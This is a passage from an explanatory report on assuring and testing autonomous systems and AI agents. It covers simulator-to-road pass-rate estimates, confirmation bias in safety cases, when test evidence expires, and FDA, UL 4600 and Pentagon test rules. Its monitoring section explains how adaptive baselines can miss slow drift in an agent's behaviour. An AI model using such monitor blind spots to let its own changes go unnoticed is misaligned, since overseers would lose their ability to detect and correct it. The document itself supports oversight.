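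In this invented example, the vehicle passes 95% of 10,000 simulated cases. On the road, it passes 98% of the cases it passed in the simulator and 40% of those it failed. The estimated pass rate on the road is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 95.1%.

To find the 98% and the 40%, testers have to repeat some of the simulated cases on a closed street. If they repeat 200, about 190 will be simulator passes, and the vehicle might pass 186 of those on the street. With a sample that size, the true pass rate for those cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%, so the overall estimate ranges from roughly 92% to 96%. Another million simulated cases would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the street runs.

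At night, the first link might fall to 85%, for instance because the simulator omits the headlight glare that blinds a real camera. The estimate would then be 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 82.8%. The pass rate in the simulator is still 95%, and only the link between simulator and road results has changed. If a quarter of all encounters happen at night, the vehicle passes about 92% overall, but a company that measured the link only by day would still report 95.1%.

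Freeman and Wach's method can link a simulator to a cheap prototype, and the prototype to the final system. It also separates missed targets from false alarms and multiplies the probability of each outcome by a measure of how bad it is. In the simulated comparison of the vehicle's parts, a longer tracker memory prevented 13 failures to stop but added 27 unnecessary stops. By this measure, the longer memory is worth having if a failure to stop is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary stop.

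### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Whoever writes an assurance case knows the desired conclusion from the start. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that this encourages people to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. For example, the vehicle's engineers might blame every failed track run on the trolley that releases the dummy without asking whether the trolley also made some successful runs too easy.

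The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Part of that risk came from a later modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight.

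Haddon-Cave recommended making the cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. Defenders of assurance cases also reply that a test report or a checklist can be just as biased, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, turned this into a method in which the writer lists reasons why the claim might be false, and confidence grows only as tests rule them out. For the delivery vehicle, the list might begin with low sun, groups of children and a dirty lens. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* similarly requires writers to record doubts and resolve them.

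These methods help only if someone thinks of the right doubts, and people who did not build the system may be better at that. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before it flew, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that a second search with a different approach can find issues the first one missed, though it does not show that every issue would have caused an accident.

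### Narrower claims for agents

An evaluator can check each row of the delivery vehicle's argument, but when the system is an agent, several rows can fail together. This is why Richard and colleagues call the argument the weak link. Even if the claim is clear and the results are carefully collected, agents weaken the eight assumptions that connect the results to the claim.

In one scenario, a naval system maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It includes its own inferences without distinguishing them from observations. These inferences influence what the system does later, although they did not exist when testers examined it. Freezing its memory would keep the test results valid but stop the system from updating its picture of the ships.

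Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods do not support broad claims about how such a system behaves. They think evaluators can still support narrower ones as the methods mature. For the shop's complaints agent, these might be:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited role | The agent handles complaints about single orders under 100 euros, using four named tools | Test complaints sampled from that range | Customers who deliberately look for its limits |
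| Correct path | The tests detect a refund paid before the order lookup, even if the refund was due | Rules checked against recorded trajectories | Judgements that nobody can write as a rule |
| Enforced limit | No order receives two refunds | Duplicate requests sent to the payment service | Refunds to the wrong customer |
| Known variation | From the same starting notes, the agent succeeds in about 90% of runs | Ten repeats of 50 complaints | Individual complaints on which it always fails |

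Limiting the role works best where people can describe the operating conditions in advance. Richard and colleagues take this idea from automated driving, where engineers can list weather, road types and speeds. They expect it to transfer less easily to military command, because an enemy tries to create situations outside the list. Fraudsters pose a milder version of this problem for a shop.

Because an agent's behaviour can vary from run to run, some rules about it can only be probabilistic. A "behavioural contract" states what the agent must do and the minimum probability with which it will comply. Many of these methods are described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Richard and colleagues also did not assess what evidence could show that a person can supervise an agent effectively. Until criteria for such evidence exist, they write, a commitment to human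 oversight relies on an operator being present.

### When evidence expires

Whoever accepts an assurance case should also know what would make it out of date. The company can manage this in four steps:

1. For each result, record the versions, settings, people and conditions it depended on.
2. When one of these changes, mark every result that depended on it.
3. Withdraw or narrow the affected claims until the team has repeated the tests.
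4. Name the person who has to do this, and set a date on which the judgement lapses even if nobody has reported a change.

The table applies these steps to the vehicle and the shop's agent.

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that survives | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detector scores, and track and simulator runs with the old detector | Brake tests, and planner tests with true positions | New misses, detector with tracker, the vehicle on the track |
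| New camera | The same, plus the link between simulator and road | Brake tests, and the direct stop connection | Detection in each kind of light, timing, paired simulator and street runs |
| Permission for the agent to issue vouchers | Claims about what the agent cannot give away, and runs where a voucher was a possible answer | The payment service's refusal of a second refund | Hostile requests for vouchers, and complaints that could bring both a voucher and a refund |
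| New operators | The share of errors that operators catch | Detector tests, and track runs without an operator | Unannounced simulated failures during ordinary shifts |
| A month of accumulated notes | Runs that started from empty notes, including the measured variation | Limits that other software enforces | The same complaints from a copy of the current notes |

Filling in the column of surviving evidence requires knowing how the system's parts affect one another. Brake test results still apply after the detector is replaced because the detector cannot affect how far the vehicle travels once the brakes are on. But before the company gave the detector and the video software separate processors, an update to the video software could have slowed the detector. A team that didn't know about the shared processor would have kept timing results that no longer applied.

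Repeating all 299 track runs for every new detector would take two weeks per release, or about eight weeks a year. If the new detector's misses look harmless, the team might count some of the old runs as prior knowledge, but it should state in the case that it has done so. There is less room for such savings when an agent is added to a team of agents. Richard and colleagues cite Reid and colleagues (2025), who do not accept tests of the new agent in isolation as evidence about the team it joins.

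Changes caused by accumulated memory are the hardest to manage because they have no release date. Richard and colleagues describe designs that freeze the parts of a system that act and let only designated parts adapt. They also suggest renewing approval when measured behaviour changes, as aviation and nuclear regulators do in some cases. They consider how large a change should trigger renewal to be a primary unresolved question.

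### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody reported, but counting accidents is a slow way to detect them. Suppose vehicles in the delivery fleet normally fail to stop once a month on average, and an update doubles that rate. If the company raises an alarm at four or more failures in a month, it will have a false alarm about once every four years. After the update, each month has only a 14% chance of setting off the alarm, so the company will wait seven months on average. By then the vehicles will have failed to stop about 14 times, instead of about seven.

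Events that come just before a failure give an earlier warning. The tracker drops a pedestrian who goes undetected in four pictures in a row, so the company can count how often a box disappears for exactly three pictures and then returns. If this normally happens 100 times a week, chance alone will rarely move the count by more than about 20, so a rise to 150 would stand out in the first week. Only someone who knows how the tracker works would choose to watch this count.

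The count still misses pedestrians whom the detector never finds, because the tracker only follows pedestrians who have already been detected. People have to watch a random sample of the video to find them. Monitoring the inputs is similarly limited, because it can show that the streets have become darker or snowier but not whether the detector still works well in those conditions.

Monitoring tools are less mature for agents. According to Richard and colleagues, current monitoring mostly tracks changes in the input data, shifts in the model's confidence or delayed drops in performance, while an agent's problems may appear in how it uses tools and memory. Newer monitors compare an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline that adapts over time. They can react faster than fixed thresholds, but they may treat slow deterioration as normal. If the share of cases in which the shop's agent skips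 the request for photographs rises by one percentage point a week, no week looks unusual compared with the month before, but after half a year the share has risen by 26 points. Richard and colleagues therefore advise pairing an adaptive baseline with a fixed one.

The autonomy guidebook adds active testing to monitoring. It recommends that teams keep running realistic scenarios on systems in service and have specialists try to make those systems fail, because many serious failures are too rare to appear before release. This testing costs money and can disrupt normal work.

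When monitoring finds a problem, the quickest response is often to go back to an earlier version. If the old detector is reinstalled and nothing else on the vehicle has changed, its earlier test results apply again. The earlier tests of the shop's agent would not apply in the same way, because the old version would start from notes that the new one wrote.

### What official rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, finalised in December 2024, has the most detailed approach to planned changes of the official documents considered here. It lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application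 each time.

For the hospital's X-ray service, a plan might cover retraining on images from a new scanner and specify a fixed test set and a minimum score. Using the software to look for tumours instead of fractures would change its intended use and fall outside the plan. The guidance also recommends assessing how the modifications affect one another and the rest of the device, effects that a score for the retrained network alone would not show. Following the guidance is voluntary, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally needs a new submission.

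UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous road vehicle, including matters such as maintenance. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard sets no pass mark for driving. It connects monitoring to the case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If the delivery company claims that its vehicles brake unnecessarily no more than once an hour, but the logs show three times an hour, the claim is false and the company has to revise the case.

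Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires US military programmes to test the AI model together with other components, the people who use it and the system as a whole. Operational testers must have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and must keep an independent test set that developers do not see. Each programme must also plan for monitoring and decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service, since the manual does not specify the triggers. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a military counterpart of the shop's agent if that counterpart ran on a language model.

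In July 2026, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) still listed the manual in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with no recorded amendment. The manual may soon change, because the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. The autonomy guidebook covers assurance cases and testing in service more fully than the manual does, but it is guidance that no programme has to follow.

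Applying the rules also takes people. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that staff cuts had allowed weapons with undocumented shortcomings to reach users. In August, the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon expects cuts to the independent test office to save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. Both sources concern weapons in general, but AI-enabled weapons depend on the same office. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policy, including iterative testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven.
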